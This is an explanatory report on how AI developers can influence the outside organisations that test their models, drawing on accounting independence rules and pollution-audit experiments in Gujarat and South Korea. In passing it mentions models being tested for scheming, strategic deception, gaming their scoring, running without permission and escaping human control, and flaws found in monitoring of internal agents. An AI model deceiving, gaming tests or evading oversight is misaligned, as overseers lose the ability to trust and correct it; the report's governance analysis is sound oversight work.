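# Institutional mechanisms for insulating AI evaluators from developer influence

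## How AI developers can influence the organisations that test their models

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users. Many also let an outside organisation, called an evaluator, run its own tests or check the developer's work. OpenAI describes outside testing as a protection against self-confirmation.

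An evaluator can offer that protection only if it is independent, meaning free from interests and pressures that could change what it looks for, finds or reports. In AI testing, the developer usually chooses the evaluator, grants it access and sometimes pays it. Accountants, factory inspectors and ship surveyors have long worked for the firms they inspect. Some of their industries have tried to limit the firms' influence by having a regulator or a lottery pick the inspector. Others have limited how long inspectors may serve one client, barred them from also selling that client advice, required two firms to audit together, or accredited inspectors and held them liable for careless work. Whether any of these measures would help in AI depends on the points at which the developer can influence the evaluation.

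### What an outside evaluation involves

An evaluation starts from a question about a model, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, the work of nine countries and the European Union, lists the steps for automated tests in order: evaluators define what they want to measure, select a set of tasks, fix the rules for prompting and scoring, run the tasks and look for errors. Evaluators also adjust prompts and settings to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, because a model can fail a test under default settings and still have the ability being tested. Good elicitation takes time, computing power and sometimes a version of the model that ordinary users never see, and the developer controls most of these when the model is unreleased.

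Some evaluations involve no new tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member developers, distinguishes work that confirms the developer's own results from work in which evaluators apply their own methods. Outside experts may also just supply skills or staff that the developer lacks.

Non-profits, companies and government institutes all test developers' models, often the same one. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of developers, OpenAI listed the testers of its o3 model. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, evaluated cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities. METR, a non-profit, measured general autonomy and the model's tendency to game its scoring. Pattern Labs evaluated cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and strategic deception. Developers tend to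 call all such work third-party assessment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the term more strictly. It classes contractors as second parties and argues that third parties are valuable because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) anyone can download and retrain. To test what an attacker could do with it, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful use in biology and cybersecurity, then measured whether the result reached the "High" capability level in its own safety framework. METR and other outside reviewers examined the method, and METR (2025) describes the engagement in detail.

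OpenAI chose the reviewers, as developers generally do. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative, which leaves developers free not to engage a particular assessor. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators and mentioned a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It also set out sensible criteria for independence, such as holding no equity in the developer, but Anthropic wrote these criteria itself while being the company under test.

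OpenAI next set the scope of the gpt-oss review. Recommendations counted only if they concerned better elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about mitigations. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, which is probably what the public would most want to know. Later agreements give evaluators more freedom, but the developer still sets the limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes November 2026 terms that let METR set its own priorities for an assessment of misaligned behaviour, but only within one training run that the agreement specifies.

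Developers also control how much access and time evaluators get. Evaluators can usually only send prompts and read answers, like any customer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of withheld model details and very short deadlines. The gpt-oss reviewers had more access than most. They first received a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an older model, o4-mini, and then met OpenAI's researchers. Evaluations often depend on the developer's consent. Of the fifteen evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve came from partnerships with a developer. The three without company involvement all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

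Developers pay some evaluators but not others. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but developers give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for research and engineering. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid some private consultants for testing and that payment did not depend on what they found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) includes that rule among its minimum conditions, along with editorial control, disclosure of conflicts and no significant commercial ties. Even if its fee does not depend on its findings, an evaluator still has an incentive to please the developer so that it is hired again. Other business with the developer can matter more than the fee. Goodfire, one of four organisations that signed assessment agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's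 researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and also relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

METR made 17 recommendations on gpt-oss, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as implemented, including five of the urgent ones, and classed the sixth urgent one as partially addressed. In that recommendation, METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as "High". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, registered in advance, but did not share them.

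METR's nondisclosure agreement then required it to send its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats the content of drafts as confidential. The edit was small, but the passage concerned the criteria for "High", the one urgent point on which METR found OpenAI's answer incomplete.

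Terms of publication have since improved. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risk that AI agents working inside these companies will start running without permission. None of the four had a right to approve the public report. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each could redact non-public information about itself and could leave without public notice at any point before approving such information for release. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.

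In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its top-level conclusions, disclose the redactions and say which findings relied on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz quotes comparable terms that Apollo Research negotiated with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI for anything it learns from conversations with staff, unless it can establish the information independently, and it may disclose OpenAI's refusal to provide one.

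Developers can also influence evaluators through the prospect of future engagements. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. METR offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each of these choices is defensible on its own, but they all favour the companies. METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions.

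### Tests that never happen, and bias that nobody notices

Developers can shape what gets tested through their choice of evaluator and the scope, access and time they allow, and what gets reported through draft review, redaction and the right to withdraw. Only influence over reporting leaves signs that readers can see. If an evaluator may mention a redaction, readers know that something is missing and can discount the conclusion. If the agreement never covered a risk, or the deadline left no time for proper elicitation, the published result can be a true and complete account of the tests that were run and still mislead. Payment and the hope of future work can lead an evaluator both to propose a gentler test and to describe the results more gently.

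Developers can also influence evaluators without intending to. Deliberate pressure does exist, at least as a threat. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites work showing that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection. But METR's disclosures about gpt-oss and the 2026 pilot mention no demand for a different conclusion and mostly describe METR's own caution.

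Unconscious bias is harder to prove and probably more common. A 2006 article on accountants by Don Moore and colleagues, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, described a process of "moral seduction", in which an honest professional's judgment drifts towards the client's interest by small steps that each seem reasonable. This can easily happen in AI testing. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so results depend heavily on how evaluators interpret ambiguous evidence. Evaluators can also have personal ties to developers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which hosts some of those employees. Gyges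 concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, because accounting rules would probably disqualify it and Anthropic can revoke its access at will.

That claim goes further than the evidence supports. Two months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) publicly disagreed with the company. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with close ties to a developer can therefore still contradict it, but one disagreement does not show how many others evaluators never put in writing, and developers can still revoke an evaluator's access.

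### What current assessments lack

The broadest comparison with other industries comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who looked at consumer products and food, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's computer systems) and financial auditing. Against these they set AI practice as of December 2025 and found it wanting on seven dimensions:

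- Reporting is sparse. Developers sometimes do not even name the evaluators they used.
- Most evaluators have no access beyond that of ordinary users.
- Rigour varies widely, and neither side usually publishes a substantive account of the threats it has in mind.
- Standards are immature, and evaluators work under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates separately.
- Assessments capture one moment, while developers keep updating their systems.
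- Evaluators mostly examine models and seldom the company's safeguards, risk management or safety culture.
- Participation is voluntary, and evaluators depend on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. They place the best current work, such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, at the first level. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the fourth, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for evaluators or for groups that promote auditing, so they have an interest in seeing more of it, but their account is consistent with what METR and OpenAI have disclosed. The finding on access is the most out of date, because Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, though that access also depends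 on the developer granting it.

### Which mechanism answers which channel

The table pairs each channel with the remedy that other industries would suggest. "None" marks a channel that no such remedy reaches.

| Channel of influence | What it affects | Mechanism meant to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Testing and reporting | Assignment by a regulator, a neutral body or a lottery |
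| Setting the scope | Testing | Accreditation, in part, if its standards fix a minimum scope |
| Granting access to models, data and staff | Testing | **None** |
| Setting the time allowed | Testing | **None** |
| Paying the evaluator | Testing and reporting | Assignment combined with payment from a common fund |
| Buying advice or other services from it | Testing and reporting | Ban on advisory work for the firm under test |
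| Asking for changes to the draft | Reporting | Contractual right to publish |
| Blocking publication or leaving silently | Reporting | Contractual right to publish |
| Redacting evidence as confidential | Reporting | **None**; a right to publish can only make the gap visible |
| Offering or withholding the next engagement | Testing and reporting | Assignment; mandatory rotation, which ends the engagement on a fixed date |
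| Familiarity and unconscious bias | Testing and reporting | Rotation; joint audits; back-checks, in which someone else repeats the measurement; liability for negligent work |
| Friendships and job moves within a small field | Testing and reporting | **None** in full; disclosure and waiting periods between jobs help |

Nearly all of these mechanisms act on the evaluator: who it is, who pays it and what penalties it faces for careless work. The developer still decides how much access and time the evaluator gets and what it must keep confidential. A regulator could pick an evaluator by lottery, pay it from a public fund and replace it every three years, and the developer could still give it only a week and the same access as a customer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest an arbitration authority that would settle access disputes based on the evaluation's needs rather than the company's preferences.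 Such a body would need legal power over developers. The last gap in the table has more to do with the small size of the field. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do this work. Evaluators and developers will therefore keep hiring from the same pool of people.

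## The accounting profession's independence code applied to an AI evaluator

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit them, so the accounting profession has had to decide which ties between auditors and clients are acceptable. The international ethics code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) gives accountants a general method for judging any tie and adds specific rules for the common ones. The method is partly meant to deter accountants from assuming that anything the code does not prohibit is acceptable.

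The accountant first looks for threats, meaning circumstances that could compromise objectivity or another of the code's principles. The accountant then evaluates each threat by imagining how a "reasonable and informed third party" would judge it. This person is impartial, knows everything the accountant knows or ought to know, and has enough expertise to understand it. A threat is acceptable if the third party would probably conclude that the accountant still complies with the principles. If not, the accountant must remove the cause, apply a safeguard such as a review by an uninvolved expert, or turn down the work. The accountant must also consider the combined effect of multiple threats and reassess them when the facts change.

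The code requires both independence of mind and independence in appearance. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts so significant that the third party would probably conclude that the accountant's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is evidence of independence of mind. It does not show independence in appearance, which depends on METR's ties rather than its findings. Appearance matters because outsiders cannot inspect a state of mind, and some already distrust evaluators. For example, *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the accusation that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies "despite claiming otherwise".

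IESBA sorts threats into five categories, all of which can arise in AI testing:

- **Self-interest:** a financial or other interest sways the accountant's judgment. An evaluator hoping for next year's contract faces this threat.
- **Self-review:** the accountant fails to judge properly some earlier work, by the same person or firm, on which the current job relies. This can happen when an evaluator tests safeguards that it helped design.
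- **Advocacy:** the accountant promotes the client's position to the point of losing objectivity, as an evaluator might after publicly defending a developer's decision to release a model.
- **Familiarity:** a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work.
- **Intimidation:** real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively. A hint that access might end would be enough.

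The code's strictest rules apply to audits of financial statements. Testing an AI model is closer to the work in Part 4B, which covers other kinds of assurance, such as checks on greenhouse gas statements or on compliance with a law. *Alignment of Part 4B of the Code to ISAE 3000 (Revised)* explains that IESBA revised that part to match ISAE 3000, the international standard for such engagements. Most AI evaluators are not accountants, so the code does not bind them, but there is a precedent for extending it. IESBA (2025) wrote its sustainability assurance standards for practitioners of any profession. Most of these provisions take effect on 15 December 2026, according to IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025).

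Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that AI assurance should borrow the accounting profession's independence rules, because rebuilding them wastes time and risks a weaker result. Brown's firm, BABL AI, works in the AI assurance market. It lobbied the European Commission to use ISAE 3000 in its audit rules for large online platforms, and the Commission did so. Brown reports that the assurance framework worked in those audits, but auditors struggled to find criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved.

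### An invented evaluator put to the test

In this invented example, a developer called Orrin states that its unreleased model stays below the danger thresholds in its safety framework. Orrin hires Fernhill, an evaluator with 25 staff, to test the model and report publicly on that statement. Fernhill earns 40% of its income from Orrin and owns a small block of Orrin's shares. It employs an engineer who trained the model at Orrin until four months ago and a bookkeeper who left Orrin three years ago. Fernhill also helped write the safety framework last year, and it can use the model only as long as Orrin permits.

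The shares are the easiest issue to settle, because IESBA's rules bar the firm, everyone on the team and their immediate families from holding any direct financial interest in the client, however small. Neither disclosure nor a second reviewer fixes the problem, so Fernhill must sell the shares or decline the engagement. If the engineer joins the team, the ban also covers any Orrin shares the engineer kept. Shares owned by a colleague outside the team are a matter for judgment.

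Proposals for AI differ on how much of the accounting code to copy. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a similar rule, under which people must step aside if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company. Brundage and colleagues would forbid direct holdings only for lead auditors and ask everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs, because many experts own such shares and former employees of private companies often cannot sell them quickly. Under this looser rule, a specialist who stands to gain if the model is released on time could still run the decisive test.

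Part 4B is much vaguer about fees. It treats a client that provides a large proportion of a firm's fees as both a self-interest and an intimidation threat, but gives no percentage. The code does set percentages for audits. If a public interest entity, such as a listed company, supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the work before it issues the second year's opinion. After five such years it must resign. For other companies the threshold is 30% over five years, and it triggers an outside review rather than resignation. Fernhill exceeds both thresholds. Brundage and colleagues doubt that benchmarks of 10% or 15% suit a field with so few developers. The audit rules already have an exception that could apply. A firm may stay on if a regulator or professional body agrees that this serves the public interest, for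 instance because no other firm could do the job.

An evaluator that takes no fee, like METR, avoids this threat. But the code also forbids gifts of more than trivial value, and the free model usage METR receives might count as one.

The IESBA code treats the two former employees differently. It bars from the team anyone who was an employee with significant influence over the report's subject during the period the report covers. If the report covers the model's training, the engineer is barred. The code sets no waiting period for people who left earlier. Their eligibility depends on what position they held, how long ago they left and what they will do on the team, and on those criteria the bookkeeper can stay.

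Moves from evaluator to developer matter too, because a tester who hopes for a job at Orrin has a reason to please it. Part 4B requires firms to make team members report when they start negotiating a job with a client, and suggests taking them off the work. The code imposes a waiting period only for audits of public interest entities. A key audit partner may not take an influential post with the client until it has issued accounts that cover at least twelve months and that the partner had no part in auditing. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Where a long one would exclude too many people, they would let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit.

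Fernhill's help with the safety framework is a self-review threat, because Fernhill would be relying on thresholds that it helped to set. The code allows a firm to give advice as long as the client's management makes the decisions, but forbids the firm to take on a management responsibility, such as setting policy, for what it will assess. If Orrin did decide on the thresholds, Fernhill could use different staff for the test and bring in a reviewer who had no part in the framework. With 25 staff, Fernhill may not have enough people to keep the roles separate. It would then have to narrow the job, for example by measuring what the model can do and leaving someone else to judge whether the thresholds make sense. Some regimes ban advisory work like Fernhill's help with the framework.

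### Access, and the verdict

The code's largest gap is its handling of dependence on access. Fernhill can easily identify the prospect of losing the model as an intimidation threat, and its wish to use the model for future research as a self-interest threat. But it cannot remove the cause of these threats, because only Orrin or a legislature can give it a secure right to use the model. It cannot apply a safeguard either, because IESBA defines safeguards as actions that the accountant takes. A legal right of access would count in Fernhill's favour when it evaluated the threats, but Fernhill cannot create one. Its only remaining option is to decline the work, and every other evaluator that needs permission to test the model would have to decline for the same reason.

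When a client withholds evidence, auditors can qualify their opinion, which is a partial remedy. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal. This penalises Orrin for obstructing the current test but does not protect Fernhill from losing the next one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends settling access rights before work begins. Evaluators would get what they ask for by default, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. Such a contract would help for as long as it lasts. Brown lists three things that the profession's standards lack for AI: criteria for technical claims, guidance for systems whose outputs vary from run to run, and people trained in both assurance and AI. The list omits access, though that is probably where the profession's independence rules transfer least well.

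As things stand, Fernhill must decline because of the shares alone. Even if it sold them, kept the engineer off the team and left the thresholds to someone else, one company would still provide 40% of its income and control its access to the model. The code requires Fernhill to consider those two threats together, and a reasonable third party would probably not accept a public verdict on Orrin's safety under those conditions. They might accept a narrower report on the model's measured capabilities if an outsider reviewed the work and a contract guaranteed access until publication.

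### Evaluators as judges of their own bias

Fernhill reached that verdict by imagining what an impartial person would think. If Fernhill's own judgment has already drifted towards Orrin's view, the judgment it attributes to that person will have drifted too. Don Moore, who described "moral seduction" among accountants, has also argued, together with Max Bazerman and George Loewenstein, that auditors' bias is largely unconscious. If they are right, an honest and conscientious evaluator can apply the whole method and still get the wrong answer.

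IESBA partly concedes the point by acknowledging in its code that conscious or unconscious bias affects accountants' judgment when they identify, evaluate and address threats, which are all the stages of its method. The code lists eight kinds of bias, including confirmation bias, groupthink and automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. Automation bias could easily arise in AI testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, its scale forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Against all eight biases, the code suggests seeking expert advice, consulting others and training, but people who do not know they are biased have little reason to ask for advice.

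Forensic science has faced the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues cite work showing that bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, even without conscious intent. They suggest borrowing the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use and, where possible, mixing simulated cases into routine work so that evaluators do not know which cases are tests. This would measure evaluators' performance instead of relying on them to recognize their own bias. Such tests would be hard to stage in AI, though, because a simulated case would have to look like a real client's model to reveal a bias towards clients.

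Defenders of the code can reply that its flat bans deal with the worst cases. A ban on shares works equally well on biased and unbiased people, because nobody has to estimate how much the shares matter. The code also flatly bans fees that depend on the result, serving as a director of the client, and testing a subject over which one recently had significant influence. This reply is partly right, but in Fernhill's case the bans settled only the shares and the engineer. The 40% of income, the help with the framework and the revocable access were left to Fernhill's own judgment, and they would probably influence its report more than a small block of shares would.

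The audit rules suggest addressing the fee problem with a fixed limit, which works like a ban but still needs someone to enforce it. Under Part 4B, a firm that discovers its own breach assesses how serious it is and, if it thinks it can remedy the breach, discusses how with whoever engaged it or with the client's governing body. In AI testing, both are usually part of the developer. The firm must also document its reasoning about serious threats to its independence, so an outside body could in principle check whether it applied the hypothetical third-party test too leniently. AI evaluators would need such a body for this documentation to be of much use.

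### Friendships and a shared mission

The code sets different rules for different personal relationships. IESBA bars people from an assurance team if an immediate family member is a director of the client or has significant influence over the information under review. A team member with a close friend in such a position must consult under the firm's procedures, which may lead to a change of duties. Gyges thought that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR, but under IESBA's rules for non-audit assurance, friendships alone would not automatically disqualify it.

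The code does not address a situation in which evaluators and developers' staff across a whole field know each other and think alike. Kalkar and colleagues relay a warning that the two groups share social networks and similar schools of thought about AI risk, which could produce a monoculture. They present this as a danger but do not measure its effect on findings. The code's advocacy threat comes close, but it concerns promoting a client's position, whereas an evaluator and a developer may have held the same belief long before they met. A shared belief could also distort results in either direction. Evaluators might trust a developer because its staff seem to care about safety, or might find danger too readily because their own mission assumes it. Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have views but ask them not to let those views decide the result in advance. They admit that nobody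 yet has a good way to gauge ideological conflicts, and Fernhill cannot remove such conflicts by selling its shares, as it could a financial one.

Closer access will make familiarity harder to avoid. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. METR considered some of them far from obvious without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making such arrangements continuous. IESBA considers long service and frequent contact, among other factors, when gauging a familiarity threat, but it also calls understanding the client fundamental to audit quality. As a compromise, it lets a lead partner on audits of public interest entities serve seven years, followed by a five-year cooling-off period. Part 4B lets the firm set both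 periods. Seven years is too long for an evaluator who works in a developer's offices every day, and a limit of a year or two per person would be more sensible.

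## Auditors assigned by lottery or by the state: factories in Gujarat and companies in South Korea

If a regulator or a lottery assigned evaluators, Orrin could no longer decide whether to rehire Fernhill. Assignment is mainly meant to prevent opinion shopping, in which a firm chooses or replaces its auditor to get a more favourable report.

### How researchers detect opinion shopping

Few companies would admit to opinion shopping, and comparing their audit opinions before and after a change of auditor can miss it. A company in financial trouble is likely to get an unfavourable opinion from any auditor, so it can improve its chances by switching and still not get a favourable one.

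In 2000 the accounting researcher Clive Lennox published a method for detecting whether companies switch auditors to get better opinions. He used data on many companies to estimate each one's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it hired a new one. If these chances were 40% and 25%, switching would cut the company's risk by 15 percentage points. If companies dismiss their auditors more often when switching offers a larger cut, they are probably shopping for opinions, even though some fail to get the one they want.

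Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies between 1996 and 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others, which is consistent with companies reacting to an opinion they expected. In Spain, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that companies shopped successfully for opinions by changing audit firm, but saw no sign that they did so by changing only the partner in charge.

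Some companies that appear to be shopping for a favorable opinion switch for better reasons. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm and then received better opinions about their ability to stay in business. The researchers concluded that these companies mostly wanted larger offices with relevant expertise. On the other hand, Lennox's 17% covers only dismissals, so it leaves out auditors who keep a client by softening their opinion.

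Nobody can yet apply this method to AI because it requires many opinions in standard categories, and AI evaluators have published far too few. When Anthropic declined the British institute's tests, outsiders had no way to estimate what the institute would have found. The case for assigning AI evaluators therefore depends on evidence from other industries, the best of which comes from Indian factories.

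### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a scheme requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the later experiment had to hire private audit firms, which measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme was strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

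Gujarat already had forms of accreditation and rotation, yet plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors evidently did not take them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that were subject to private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

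- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but the visits were unannounced. The colleges never audited these plants themselves.
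- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect the visits. This let them compare reported and true emissions in both groups.

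The old system was largely corrupt. The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, fine particles that harm health, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but in the back-checks 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where a plant looks compliant without attracting attention. The back-checks showed no such cluster, so plants had not produced it by cleaning up just enough to comply. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure near the limit than to document a very low one.

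| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and reduced the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70%. Auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the back-checks found, so some false reporting continued.

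Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few plants with extreme readings also accounted for a substantial part of the average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the effect shrank by between a third and a half, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

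The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. An independent evaluation of an AI model would achieve little if nobody could delay the release or penalise the developer.

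### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of the 34 in the second, audited both factories that had hired them and factories assigned to them by lottery in the same season. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. The difference across all firms was 15 points.

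This comparison rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest or more skilled auditors. It also makes it unlikely that higher pay helped only by giving audit firms more money for equipment and staff, because a firm could have used these at all its plants. The result is less certain on the strictest measure, the gap between an auditor's reading and the back-check of the same plant. When each firm is compared with itself, the estimated improvement on this measure falls from 0.21 to 0.15 standard deviations and is no longer statistically significant.

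This finding complicates accreditation, which tries to separate trustworthy inspectors from the rest, because in Gujarat the same firm could be trustworthy at one factory and not at another. Likewise, an AI evaluator's good record with one developer would be weak evidence about its work for a developer that offered different terms.

The experiment is weaker evidence about unconscious bias, which probably matters more in AI testing than deliberate fabrication. An auditor who invents a reading without taking a sample does so knowingly, and random checks and a secure fee give that auditor reason to stop. They might have much less effect on an evaluator who sincerely interprets ambiguous evidence in a developer's favour. Assignment should still weaken one source of that bias, the wish to keep a client, but the Gujarat results do not measure by how much.

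Nor do they show what assignment achieves by itself. Plants under the new system got the lottery, the central pool and the back-checks together, so the experiment measures only the effect of the package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other:

- With assignment alone, an auditor whose fee does not cover the measurements still has a reason to skip them.
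- With higher pay alone, auditors can pocket the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.
- With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win clients.

Two findings suggest that checking and accuracy pay had effects of their own. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. At plants under the old system, auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else might explain the differences. There is no similar evidence for the lottery alone, so the Gujarat experiment is not evidence for assigning AI evaluators without checking their work.

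Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, the regulator's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed price. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the experimental system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. They warn that the gains might fade over time, for instance if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with auditors.

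India has since adopted random assignment nationally, under rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025 for matching registered auditors to projects. Auditors on government assignments may also enter the premises, take samples and obtain any documents they need. A state that assigned AI evaluators could also give them a legal right of access, which a lottery alone does not provide.

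### South Korea's designated auditors

Until 1984, South Korea's professional institute of accountants assigned auditors to check companies' accounts, according to *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013). Critics thought this produced poor audits because auditors had no incentive to improve. The government then let companies choose their own auditors, and critics blamed poor audits on unrestrained competition. In 1991 the financial regulator began to designate auditors for companies it considered risky, such as those with high debts or bad audit reviews.

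Bae and colleagues studied these selective designations for the years 1993 to 2008 and found no consistent evidence that they improved audits. Under designation, auditors worked fewer hours and companies had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates. Large accruals in either direction suggest that an auditor let managers shape the accounts. An earlier study by Kim and Yi had found smaller accruals at designated companies, but the result changed once Bae and colleagues also compared each of those companies with itself in years without designation.

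One possible reason is that the auditors still hoped to keep the client. Designations usually lasted only a year or two, after which companies could choose again, and about half kept the auditor the regulator had picked. However, Bae and colleagues found much the same when they looked only at designations of more than three years, where the law forced a change of auditor anyway. Their measures of quality are indirect, so this does not prove that assignment fails, but it fits the view that assignment needs other safeguards. Korea changed who chose the auditor without adding the central payment and surprise re-measurement that Gujarat tested.

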